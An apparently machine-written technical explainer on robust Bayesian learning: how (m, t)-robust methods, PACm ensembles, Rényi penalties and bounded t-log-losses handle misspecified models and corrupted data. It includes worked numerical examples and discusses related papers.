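# Osvaldo Simeone's work on robust Bayesian learning: training ensembles when the model is wrong or the data are corrupted

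## What Bayesian learning assumes about the model and the data

Bayesian learning trains a machine-learning model by keeping many candidate settings of the model and weighting each by how well it agrees with the data and with prior knowledge. It assumes that some setting matches the process that produced the data, and that the training data come from the same source as the data the model will be used on. Engineers can rarely guarantee either assumption. In 2022 and 2023, Matteo Zecchin, Sangwoo Park, Osvaldo Simeone, Marios Kountouris and David Gesbert developed a version of Bayesian learning for cases where both fail.

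Zecchin, Park and colleagues introduced (m, t)-robust Bayesian learning in *Robust PACm* (2022). Training scores the joint prediction of m models, and t limits the effect of any single bad data point. They claim that the resulting predictions fit the true data better, and have more accurate confidence levels, where the standard method fails. A revised version of the paper appeared in IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems in 2023. A companion paper, *Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI* (2022), explains the method to communication engineers and applies it to radio problems such as locating a transmitter from its signal strength.

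Zecchin is first author of both papers. The work is the last part of Zecchin's doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning Approaches to Wireless Communication Networks* (2022), which Gesbert and Kountouris supervised at the French engineering school EURECOM. Zecchin also spent six months in Simeone's group at King's College London. According to a note in *Robust PACm*, Simeone took an active role in defining the problem and the tools and in writing the text, Park worked on the tools and the experiments, and Gesbert and Kountouris supervised. Simeone left King's in 2025 and is now Professor of Information Engineering at Northeastern University London, according to the university's profile, *Osvaldo Simeone*.

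### One parameter vector or many

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector θ. For each θ, the model assigns a probability p(x | θ) to a data point x. Ordinary training, which the group calls frequentist, looks for the single θ with the lowest loss on the training data. The usual loss is the log-loss, −log p(x | θ), which is small when the model assigns a high probability to the observed data point.

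The training loss only approximates the loss on all the data the source could produce, and the approximation is poor when there are few data points. Quite different parameter vectors may fit the data almost equally well, but ordinary training keeps only one. Zecchin and colleagues argue in the wireless paper that this matters especially in radio, where engineers can collect only a little data before channel conditions change.

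Bayesian learning starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameter vectors chosen before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution q(θ). For example, suppose a coin is either fair or loaded to land heads 80% of the time, with equal prior weight on each possibility, and it lands heads three times in a row. The probability of three heads is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the loaded one. Ordinary training selects the loaded coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.80. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the probability of three heads and rescales, giving the loaded coin a weight of about 0.80 and the fair coin 0.20, so the averaged forecast is 0.74. This forecast is lower because three tosses are too little evidence to rule out the fair coin. After 30 tosses with 24 heads, the fair coin would have only 0.3% of the weight, and the two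 forecasts would be nearly equal.

### The free energy

Bayes' rule is also the solution of an optimisation problem, and the group's method starts from this second description. The quantity to minimise is the free energy:

J(q) = E_q[ L(θ) ] + (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

Here L(θ) is the average loss of model θ over the n training points, and E_q is the average over models drawn from q. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q(θ)/p(θ)). It is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q moves away. The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets the weight of the data against the prior. As β grows without limit, q concentrates on the single vector that ordinary training finds, while q approaches the prior as β shrinks towards zero. The vocabulary comes from thermodynamics. Jose and Simeone (2020) recount in *Free Energy Minimization* that Helmholtz and Gibbs used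 "free energy" for the part of a system's energy that can do work.

With the log-loss and β = n, the minimiser is exactly the posterior of Bayes' rule. To see this, multiply J by n, which does not move the minimum, and write everything as one average:

n · J(q) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ) − Σ log p(xᵢ | θ) ]

The three logarithms combine into the logarithm of a ratio, with q(θ) on top and the prior times the probability of the data underneath. Divide the bottom by its total over all θ, call that total Z, and it becomes a proper distribution, namely the posterior. So

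n · J(q) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log Z

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The posterior is therefore the q that minimizes J. In the coin example after three heads, n · J is 1.14 for the posterior, 1.36 for a q that puts all its probability on the loaded coin, and 1.37 for a q equal to the prior.

(Readers who compare the papers should watch β. The wireless paper sums the loss over the data instead of averaging it, so there the ordinary posterior sits at β = 1. In Zecchin's seminar slides of September 2022, *Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI*, β multiplies the KL term, and a large β favours the prior.)

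"Generalized Bayesian" methods treat training as an optimisation problem and change its parts. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, name three parts that can be replaced: the loss, the divergence that keeps q near the prior, and the set of distributions q is chosen from. For example, someone interested only in the median of a quantity can use |θ − x| as the loss and get a posterior over the median without writing down a probability model.

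Log-loss has a natural scale because probabilities must sum to one, but other losses do not. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that multiplying a loss by a constant does not change the best parameter but does change how widely the posterior spreads around it. The modeller therefore has to choose β, and the resulting uncertainty depends on that choice.

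Zecchin and colleagues replace the loss, and in an extension they also replace the KL penalty to protect against a badly chosen prior. They restrict the set of allowed q because nobody can compute the exact posterior of a sizeable neural network. For a radio classifier with 16,404 parameters, they use a normal distribution for each parameter and optimise its mean and variance. Even so, the computation required remains an objection to Bayesian learning. *Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists it alongside sensitivity to a wrong prior or a wrong model, and adds that the approach does not help when only a pre-trained model is available.

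### Which predictor the guarantee covers

There are two ways to make predictions with a trained q. A Gibbs predictor draws one θ at random from q and uses that model alone. An ensemble predictor averages the probabilities that many models give, in practice perhaps ten draws from q. Their losses differ in the order of two operations:

Gibbs loss: E_q[ −log p(x | θ) ]

Ensemble loss: −log E_q[ p(x | θ) ]

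If the coin from the example lands tails on the fourth toss, the Gibbs loss is 1.43 and the ensemble loss is 1.35. The ensemble loss can never exceed the Gibbs loss because the logarithm is concave.

The free energy contains the Gibbs loss, and its theoretical support is a PAC-Bayes bound on the loss of Gibbs predictors (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with the simpler case of choosing among M fixed models whose loss lies between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, no model's loss on new data exceeds its training loss by more than C · √(log(M/δ) / (2n)). The bound grows with M because the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one has a low training loss by luck. A neural network has infinitely many candidates, which makes this bound infinite,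 so PAC-Bayes theory replaces log M with KL(q ‖ p). This KL divergence equals log M when the prior p is uniform over M models and q puts all its probability on one of them.

For a loss between 0 and C and a β fixed in advance, the inequalities that Jose and Simeone set out lead to a bound that holds for every q at once, again with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_q[ loss on new data ] ≤ J(q) + βC²/(8n) + (1/β) · log(1/δ)

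Only J(q) depends on q, so minimising the free energy also minimises the bound. This is a better reason to use Bayesian learning than faith in the prior, because the bound holds even if the prior is wrong, provided it was chosen without looking at the data. The log-loss does not quite fit the bound's assumptions because it has no upper limit C. In *PACm-Bayes*, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) address this by adding a term that does not depend on q and that they can bound under further assumptions.

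The bound still applies to the loss of a Gibbs predictor, whereas users of Bayesian learning normally deploy the ensemble. It also holds for the ensemble, whose loss is never larger, but it may be very loose. Morningstar and colleagues show that the lowest achievable Gibbs and ensemble losses are equal if the model is right. If the model is wrong, they can differ greatly, and a criterion built on the Gibbs loss then optimizes the wrong quantity.

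### A wrong model and corrupted data

A model is misspecified when no θ makes p(x | θ) equal to the distribution that produced the data. Suppose the coin lands heads 65% of the time, but the model still allows only 50% or 80%. After 1,000 tosses with 650 heads, Bayes' rule has moved nearly all the weight to the fair coin, which is slightly closer to the true coin in KL divergence. The forecast probability of heads is then 0.50, whereas equal weights on the two coins would have given the correct 0.65. The forecast may be decent early in training, while q is still spread out, but it gets worse with more data.

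This behaviour is not limited to the example. Jewson reports that, under regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates around the parameter closest to the truth in KL divergence, and more data generally does not correct the error. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) reports that generalized posteriors built from other losses also usually settle on a single member of the model class in ordinary parametric models, so changing the loss alone will not restore the ensemble.

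Corrupted data are a different trouble. The group describes them with a formula from the statistician Peter Huber's work of 1964:

training distribution = (1 − ε) × true distribution + ε × outlier distribution

The contamination ratio ε is the expected share of outliers in the training data, while test data come only from the true distribution. Zecchin and colleagues add that the formula is useful mainly when outliers fall where true data are rare. In radio, outliers might come from a neighbouring transmitter that was active while someone recorded the training signals.

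A richer model can fix misspecification but not contamination. If the coin model allows every probability between 0 and 1, it includes the true probability of 0.65. But suppose a thermometer is in a room at about 20 °C, and its faulty logger records −40 for one reading in ten. A model flexible enough to fit any distribution will learn a second peak at −40 with a tenth of the probability, and with more data it will learn that peak more precisely. It will match the training distribution, which is different from the one it will face in use. The wireless paper also distinguishes the two problems by cause. It attributes misspecification to the designer's ignorance or to small hardware that cannot run a larger model, and describes outliers as a distortion in the data that neither knowledge of the process nor computing power removes.

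A wrong model and corrupted data are harder to tell apart in practice than in the formula. Jewson notes that apparent outliers may equally mean that the model has missed something. If somebody regularly moves the thermometer into a freezer, the −40 readings are real and will recur, and a method that plays them down discards useful information. The readings alone can't show which case it is, so calling a point an outlier means making a claim about whether future data will contain others like it.

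### Measuring confidence

The group measures calibration as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone misses much of what Bayesian learning is for. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In an example from Zecchin's slides, a classifier gives four classes the probabilities 0.08, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.30, so it picks the second class with 40% confidence. Over many such cases, a calibrated classifier would be right 40% of the time. A classifier that outputs 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time is overconfident, and anyone who skips a manual check because of the 95% will be wrong four times as often as expected.

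Expected calibration error (ECE) quantifies this. To compute it, we group the test predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have 95% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other 400 have 60% for both, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

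A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be inaccurate. With ten equally common classes, a program that ignores its input and always assigns each class a probability of 10% has an ECE of zero but is right only one time in ten. Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it also doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

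Negative log-likelihood is the average log-loss on test data. It depends on both accuracy and confidence, and lower is better. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always assigns 95% probability to its answer but is right 80% of the time scores 0.64. If it assigned 80% to the same answers, it would score 0.50. For a continuous quantity such as a house price, the model gives a probability density, which can exceed 1, so good scores can be negative.

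## Training an ensemble for its joint prediction when the model is wrong

A wrong model can still predict well if the average of several settings' predictions is close to the truth, as it was when equal weights on the two coins matched the coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Bayesian learning keeps many settings, so it could in principle find such averages. It usually doesn't, because the free energy contains the average of the members' separate losses, and dropping every member except the best lowers that average the most.

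### Why the members' average loss is the wrong target

Suppose two models give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the ensemble's log-loss is 0.69. Their separate log-losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. That second figure is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two probabilities, 0.3, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. Jensen's inequality extends the comparison to any q and any data point x:

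−log E_q[ p(x | θ) ] ≤ E_q[ −log p(x | θ) ]

The two sides are equal only when all members give x the same probability, so a criterion based on the right-hand side penalises disagreement among them even where it improves the joint prediction.

The right-hand side, averaged over the data, is also a weighted average of the members' losses. Moving weight from a worse member to a better one always lowers this average, so the minimum puts all the weight on the best single model. The KL penalty counteracts this, but with β = n its weight is 1/n, which shrinks as data accumulate. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proved that this collapse onto one model is harmful exactly when some average of models predicts better than the best single one.

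The coin forecast got worse with more data, and Morningstar and colleagues found the same effect when they fitted a normal distribution with variance 1 to data from a distribution with two wide peaks. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the Bayesian prediction was 9.6 bits with five data points and would be 10.0 bits with unlimited data.

### Scoring m models at once

To remedy this, Masegosa subtracted a variance term from the average loss. This term is the variance of the members' probabilities for x, divided by twice the square of the highest probability that any θ gives to x, and averaged over the data. It is zero when all members agree and grows as they differ, so minimising the corrected loss balances how well each member fits the data against how much the members differ. The corrected loss is still an upper bound on the ensemble's loss, and it is tighter than the bound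 from Jensen's inequality. Masegosa also derived a version with a sharper variance term.

Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon built on this work in 2020 with a more direct approach, which they call PACm. They draw m models from q, average their probabilities, and only then take the logarithm:

L_m(q, x) = E[ −log( (1/m) · Σⱼ p(x | θⱼ) ) ], with θ₁, …, θ_m drawn independently from q

At m = 1 this is the Gibbs loss. Each further draw can only lower it or leave it unchanged:

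ensemble loss ≤ L_m ≤ L_(m−1) ≤ … ≤ L_1 = Gibbs loss

To see why, we can leave out each of m probabilities in turn. This gives m averages of m − 1 probabilities each, and the mean of these averages is the average of all m probabilities. Jensen's inequality then gives L_m ≤ L_(m−1). As m grows, the average over the draws approaches the average over q, and L_m approaches the ensemble loss.

The KL penalty changes too. The PAC-Bayes argument now treats the m draws as a single object, and the KL divergence between m independent draws from q and m from the prior is m times the divergence for one draw. In the notation of Zecchin and colleagues, the criterion becomes

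J_m(q) = (1/n) · Σᵢ L_m(q, xᵢ) + (m/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

Morningstar and colleagues absorb the m into their constant, so it does not appear in their formula. This difference matters when comparing results across values of m. With the group's formula and a fixed β, going from m = 1 to m = 10 makes the KL term, which penalizes departures from the prior, count ten times as much. If the weight on that term stays fixed instead, the rest of the bound gets looser. The limit that Morningstar and colleagues prove for this remaining part then grows in proportion to m, whereas it can grow as slowly as log m if that weight increases with m.

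In code, this differs from standard training by one line, which swaps the order of the average and the logarithm. The change adds almost no computation if training already uses m draws per step, but it requires about m times as many model evaluations if training used one.

### A two-point example

Suppose half the data lie at −2 and half at +2, and each model is a normal distribution of variance 1 centred at θ. If we ignore the prior, the best single model is centred at 0, where there are no data, and has a log-loss of 2.92. An alternative is a distribution q that gives probability one half each to θ = −2 and θ = +2.

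| | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 10 | limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on θ = 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Even split between −2 and +2 | 4.92 | 3.27 | 2.48 | 1.68 | 1.61 |

At m = 1, the loss of any q is 2.92 plus half the average of θ², so moving θ away from zero always raises it. The split therefore has a very poor loss, even though it makes far better predictions.

When m = 2, the loss on a data point at +2 depends on where the two draws land. Both land at +2 a quarter of the time, with a loss of 0.92. They land on opposite sides half the time, with a loss of 1.61, and both land at −2 the remaining quarter, with a loss of 8.92. The average loss is 3.27, and most of it comes from the case where both draws land at −2. With ten draws, the chance that all of them land at −2 is 1 in 1,024.

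The full split therefore beats the single model only when m is at least 3. Some spread already helps at m = 2, where a narrower split between −0.96 and +0.96 scores 2.76. But the ensemble loss of that q is 2.13, against 1.61 for the full split, so training with a small m misses a good part of the possible gain.

The variance corrections do little here. Masegosa's basic bound lowers the split's m = 1 score from 4.92 to 4.79, and the sharper version lowers it to 4.61, but both are still far above 2.92. Training several models separately and averaging them afterwards doesn't help either, because each model would end up at 0.

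Morningstar and colleagues found the same pattern in larger tests. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 points from each of three artificial regression problems and measured the KL divergence between the learned and true distributions. On data with two branches, which resemble the two-point example, the divergence was 14.21 with the standard criterion, 11.57 with Masegosa's sharper bound and 0.15 with PACm. On a sine wave whose noise the model underestimated, the values were 46.2, 2.2 and 0.2. Masegosa's bound helps a lot when the model only has the wrong noise width, but little when the data have separate peaks.

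The standard criterion's failure on the two branches came from the criterion itself, since it also failed with a more flexible q. Morningstar and colleagues replaced the plain normal distribution over the weights with a mixture of normals, and the standard criterion still scored 14.19. PACm scored 0.63, which is worse than its 0.15 with the simpler q but far better than the standard criterion. A model with two peaks built in does fit these data under the standard criterion, but the modeller has to know about the peaks in advance, and the model needs extra parameters, which is a drawback in a large network.

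Increasing m helps only up to a point. When the networks filled in the bottom half of an image from the top half, results improved quickly with m, then levelled off or got worse as m approached the number of images in a training batch. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the bound loosens or that the gradients are noisy, but do not decide between these explanations. Whatever the value of m, an ensemble that can cover every peak in the data will also cover a peak made of corrupted points.

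### When the prior is wrong

The prior can be as wrong as the model. For neural networks, engineers usually centre it at zero for every weight, mostly out of habit and because small weights tend to generalise well. The KL penalty makes a badly placed prior expensive, since it becomes very large wherever q puts probability that the prior almost rules out. Zecchin and colleagues therefore extend their method by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order t_p:

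D(q ‖ p) = 1/(t_p − 1) · log ∫ q(θ)^t_p · p(θ)^(1 − t_p) dθ

As t_p approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. Below 1 it rises more slowly where the prior is thin.

They tested it on California house prices with a small network of 10 units per hidden layer. They gave every weight a normal prior with variance 0.1 and deliberately made the prior wrong by moving its mean away from zero, by up to 1.5. The loss was the ordinary log-loss, with m = 1 or m = 10. As the mean moved farther from zero, the negative log-likelihood on test data got worse under both penalties, but more gradually with t_p = 0.5 than with KL. This advantage was clearest at m = 10. With the prior mean fixed at 1, lowering t_p helped at both values of m.

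Part of this gain may simply come from giving a bad prior less weight. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, the exponents inside the integral combine into another normal curve times a constant, and the divergence is t_p · d²/(2σ²). The KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), so order 0.5 halves the penalty in this case, as doubling β would.

The rest depends on the width of q. Consider one weight with a prior mean of 1 and variance 0.1, as in the housing test, and a q centred at 0:

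| Variance of q | KL penalty | Rényi penalty, order 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.70 | 5.10 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 8.35 | 1.01 |

For a narrow q, replacing KL with the Rényi divergence barely reduces the penalty, and doubling β would reduce it more. For a wide q, the replacement removes most of the penalty, and no single change of β could match the reductions in all three rows. So the Rényi divergence has an effect that raising β doesn't reproduce, which is to let q stay wide with little penalty when the prior is in the wrong place. The housing test varies t_p but reports no comparison with KL at a larger β, so it can't separate this effect from that of a weaker penalty overall. The stronger result at m = 10 fits either explanation, because the factor m makes the pull of a wrong prior ten times as strong if β stays the same.

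*Federated Generalised Variational Inference* (Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues, 2025) also combines a robust loss with a replaceable divergence, but for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their data. In its method, FedGVI, a central server sends the current q to each party. The party removes its own earlier contribution, uses the result as its prior, updates it on its own data and returns only the change. FedGVI generalises earlier work in this area, including a 2022 theorem by Kassab and Simeone.

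FedGVI's Rényi divergence has an extra factor of one over the order. This cancels the halving, so two normals of equal variance get the same penalty at every order, and any benefit must come from the shape of the divergence. Mildner and colleagues use orders above 1 (1.5 and 2.5) rather than below it. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% of the training labels corrupted and the data split among ten parties, the standard federated method reached 95.56% accuracy. Changing only the divergence gave 96.36%, changing only the loss to a robust one gave 97.06%, and changing both gave 97.50%. With three parties, adding the new divergence to the robust loss raised accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points.

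These tests use bad labels, and no experiment in the main text varies the prior. The robustness theorem covers outliers and assumes KL penalties throughout. In an earlier version of the abstract, Mildner and colleagues claimed that the method was provably robust to a wrong prior as well as a wrong likelihood, but in the published version they claim this only for the likelihood. FedGVI also averages the losses of individual models, so it has the same tendency to collapse as standard Bayesian learning.

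### Scoring the whole ensemble

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (October 2025) removes m. Its criterion scores the full average over q, which corresponds to the limit of large m, and keeps a KL penalty. It also allows any proper scoring rule in place of the log-loss, meaning any loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution.

In the theory, whether averaging helps depends on how the model is wrong. If the true coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model allows only 50% or 80%, no average predicts better than the 80% coin, so the ensemble should collapse onto it. For the coin that lands heads 65% of the time, an equal average matches the truth exactly, which the paper calls convex recovery. The two-point data are an intermediate case, where the split is much better than any single model but still doesn't match the true distribution.

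The paper proves that, under regularity conditions and with enough data, the new method's predictions are strictly closer to the truth than those of the standard posterior, or of a generalised one built from the same score, whenever some average of models predicts better than every single model. The predictions approach those of the best available average, so q cannot collapse onto a single model in that case. If the model is right, the new method's predictions are worse by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n. The proof that q itself converges to a definite distribution also requires convex recovery, although the experiments suggest that this result holds more widely.

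In one of those experiments, a regression with 21 parameters predicted the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. The standard posterior's intervals were too narrow at confidence levels above 90%, and the new posterior's intervals covered the data much better. In another experiment, on 5,988 golf putts, the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. This may be because there are two groups of golfers, or because a logistic curve is too simple for putting.

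The paper criticizes PACm and Masegosa's method for approximating both the objective and the posterior. The two-point example supports the criticism of the objective, since at m = 2 the narrow split scores better than the full one. The approximation to the posterior comes from restricting q to a convenient family, which loses accuracy but made training feasible for the group's radio classifier. The exact method moves a cloud of interacting parameter vectors through many small random steps, and the paper acknowledges that simple implementations are infeasible in high dimensions and need careful tuning. Unlike Bayes' rule, the exact method also has no simple way to update the old q when a new data point arrives.

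### Sampling the members jointly

A sampler published in October 2026 deals with part of this cost. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*, go back to a finite m but draw all m models together. They give a set of models the density

exp( −m · λ · S(θ₁, …, θ_m) ) · p(θ₁) · … · p(θ_m), up to a constant

where S is the average score of the set's joint prediction on the training data and λ sets the weight of the data. This density is easy to evaluate, so standard Monte Carlo samplers work on it, with their automatic tuning and their established checks for convergence.

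If the m models had to be independent draws from a single q, the log-loss version of this problem would again be PACm. Without that requirement, different members can cover different parts of the data. In the two-point example, independent pairs score 3.27 at m = 2 because in a quarter of them both models miss the data point. A joint sampler can put more probability on pairs with one model on each side. Every such pair scores 1.61, which independent draws reach only as m goes to infinity.

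McLatchie and colleagues prove that the approximation adds an error of order 1/m to the predictions, on top of the error due to limited data. The error in q itself is of order λ/m. In their theory, λ can grow with the amount of data, so keeping q accurate requires a larger m on larger data sets.

They tested the sampler on crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. With m = 16, its predictions for held-out regions were already significantly better than those of the standard posterior. At m = 256, a general-purpose sampler took about four hours to produce 4,000 draws, while one specialised for the log-loss took about two minutes. The specialised sampler works only when m · λ/n is a whole number. At m = 16, it took about as long as ordinary Bayesian inference.

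A second case study used measurements of neutrons scattering off calcium nuclei, which physicists describe with a deliberately simplified model. The standard posterior's 68% interval contained only half the observations. A posterior built from a loss that resists outliers was also overconfident, because the model's errors were systematic rather than caused by a few outliers. Scoring the joint prediction gave wider and more realistic intervals.

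The number of dimensions grows with m, and McLatchie and colleagues don't yet have a rule for choosing m. Their three case studies use models with two, nine and seven parameters, whereas ten copies of the radio classifier would have 164,040 parameters in total.

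## Limiting the effect of corrupted data with a bounded loss

An ensemble learns a peak made of outliers because the log-loss grows without limit as the probability of a data point falls. In the thermometer example, where one reading in ten is −40, suppose the other readings are all 20 and the model is a normal distribution with variance 1. When the model is centred at 20, its log-loss is 0.92 on each good reading and about 1,801 on each faulty one. Moving the centre to 14 lowers the average loss from 181 to 163, so ordinary training puts the centre at 14, even though the logger never recorded that temperature.

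### A loss with a ceiling

Zecchin and colleagues replace the logarithm with a t-logarithm. The resulting t-log-loss is

−log_t p = (1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t), for 0 ≤ t < 1

As t approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary log-loss, and at t = 0 it is 1 − p. It never exceeds 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9 and 2 at t = 0.5.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so a point's effect depends on the gradient more than on the loss itself. By the chain rule,

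∇(−log_t p) = −p^(−t) · ∇p = p^(1−t) · ∇(−log p)

Each point therefore pulls on the parameters as it would under the log-loss, multiplied by a weight of p^(1−t).

| Probability p | Log-loss | t-log-loss, t = 0.5 | Weight, t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.00000001 | 18.42 | 2.00 | 0.0001 |

With t = 0.5, the faulty thermometer readings have practically no weight, and the best centre is 20. But −40 is also a local minimum, because the good readings have no weight when the centre is there. Gradient training that starts near −40 will stay there, even though the average loss is higher than at 20. Ferrari and Yang (2010), in *Maximum Lq-likelihood estimation*, studied the same loss as a statistical tool, writing q for t, and warned that with limited data some solutions of the training equations can be bad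 estimates.

### Rare but valid points

The weight depends only on p, so training discounts a rare but valid point just as it discounts an outlier. Early in training, nearly every point has a low p and is discounted too. For example, an untrained classifier with 100 classes gives each correct label a probability of about 0.01, so at t = 0 the label's weight is also about 0.01.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured this drawback using clean labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Training with the log-loss reached 39.92% test accuracy after seven passes through the data. Training with a constant multiple of the t = 0 loss never exceeded 38.29% in 2,000 passes. They recommend a value of t between 0 and 1, where t = 1 gives the log-loss.

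A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has magnitude p^(1−t) · (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that class. Under the log-loss (t = 1), the gradient is largest for the least probable points. It peaks at p = 1/3 when t = 0.5 and at p = 1/2 when t = 0. A small t therefore works best when the model already gives most correct answers a fair probability.

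Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found support for this in language models. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, they trained existing models further on example answers, using either the log-loss or the loss with t = 0. Before this training, one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave the words of the example answers an average probability of 0.81. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 22.67% after training with the log-loss and 36.51% after training with t = 0. Training with the log-loss but ignoring every word or word fragment with a probability below 0.2 gave a slightly higher score of 38.16%.

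The result reversed on puzzles with lettering drawn with keyboard characters, where the models gave the data an average probability of only about 0.01. The model had to learn these improbable data, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles with the log-loss and none with t = 0. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses did about equally well.

### The influence of one extra point

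Zecchin and colleagues study robustness with an influence function, which measures how fast the parameters of q change as the weight of an added training point z rises from zero. This rate is the product of the inverse of the objective's curvature and a factor that contains the gradient of the loss at z. When m is large, this gradient is again the log-loss gradient times p^(1−t), where p is now the probability of z under the whole ensemble.

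In the example, each model is a normal distribution with variance 1, and q is a normal distribution with variance 1 around an adjustable centre. The ensemble's prediction therefore has variance 2. Under the log-loss, the gradient is half the distance between z and the centre, so it is 1 when the distance is 2, and 4 when the distance is 8. With t = 0.5, the gradients at those distances fall to 0.32 and 0.0007, respectively.

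The paper plots only this gradient, but the curvature also changes with t. The full influence can be worked out if the other data are unlimited and match the prediction, and the prior has no effect. Under these assumptions, the influence of a distant outlier, at a distance of 8, falls from 8 under the log-loss to 0.005 at t = 0.5. The influence of a mildly unusual point, at a distance of 2, rises slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2.

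Other robust losses produce the same kind of weight. For example, the influence function in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) also multiplies the log-loss gradient by a power of the model's density.

### The distribution that the loss aims at

Suppose the data are unlimited and the prediction P can be any distribution. The log-loss is lowest when P equals the sampling distribution s, outliers included. For the t-log-loss, we maximise the sum of s(x) · P(x)^(1−t) over all outcomes, with the probabilities P(x) adding up to 1. At the maximum, s(x) · P(x)^(−t) has the same value for every x, so

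P(x) is proportional to s(x)^(1/t)

Because 1/t is greater than 1, this sharpens the distribution: probable outcomes gain and improbable ones lose.

Zecchin and colleagues describe the target as an "escort" of the sampling distribution, but their formula for it mistakenly uses the exponent t instead of 1/t. An exponent below 1 would flatten the distribution and make outliers more prominent. Their divergence also requires 1/t, because it raises its first argument to the power t, and only s^(1/t) then becomes s. Ferrari and Yang derive 1/t. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), whom the group cites on this point, also derive it in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, where the parameter α equals 1/t. The mistake does not affect the training criterion, which uses the loss directly.

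Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the label of 30% of its training images is replaced with one drawn uniformly from all ten. An image with an obvious class then has its true label with probability 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, and each of the other labels with probability 0.03. Raising these probabilities to the power 1/t and rescaling gives the first row of the table. The second row is for an ambiguous image whose true label is one class with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4.

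| | Correct confidence | t = 1 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious image | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous image | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

At t = 1 the classifier is underconfident on clean test data, because it has learned the chance of a corrupted label along with the chance of each class. It classifies every obvious image correctly, but with only 73% confidence. Lowering t corrects this, but below some point it makes the classifier overconfident wherever the labels are truly uncertain. No single t is right for both images, since 0.7 is too high for the obvious one and 0.5 is already too low for the ambiguous one. Zecchin and colleagues observed both effects and attributed the overconfidence to the "reduced expressiveness" of t-logarithms, but the exponent 1/t explains it more directly.

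The effect of sharpening also depends on how the errors are spread. If 30% of a class's labels all change to the same wrong label, the fitted confidence at t = 0.5 is 0.84 instead of 0.985. If more than half of them do, the wrong label becomes the more probable one, and lowering t increases the model's confidence in it. Lowering t also makes the model underestimate outcomes that are real but rare. At t = 0.5, an event with a true probability of 1% gets a forecast of 0.01%.

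Zhang and Sabuncu give a theoretical argument for small t when corrupted labels are redrawn uniformly at random. At t = 0, the losses for the ten possible labels add up to 9 whatever the prediction, so random labels add the same amount to every prediction's loss and cannot change which prediction is best. Talak, Georgiou and colleagues object in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that such proofs must assume how the outliers are distributed and ignore the size of the data set. The same kind of proof would show that the squared error tolerates any outliers that average to zero, yet a single outlier can ruin a squared-error fit to a small data set.

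Other robust losses avoid the sharpening. They come from other divergences, as the log-loss comes from the KL divergence and the t-log-loss from the Tsallis divergence. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) describes a score based on the β-divergence. This score contains the same power of P(x) and subtracts an integral over all possible outcomes. The score based on the γ-divergence instead divides the power by a similar integral. Futami, Sato and Sugiyama used both divergences in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences* (2017).

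With these corrections, the best unconstrained prediction is s itself, which is an advantage when the data are clean. When the data are corrupted, a sufficiently flexible model trained with the β- or γ-divergence will learn the outliers, so the ten-class classifier would return to 73% confidence. The t-log-loss still reduces the outliers' influence.

### The full criterion

(m, t)-robust Bayesian learning applies the t-log-loss to the average prediction of m models:

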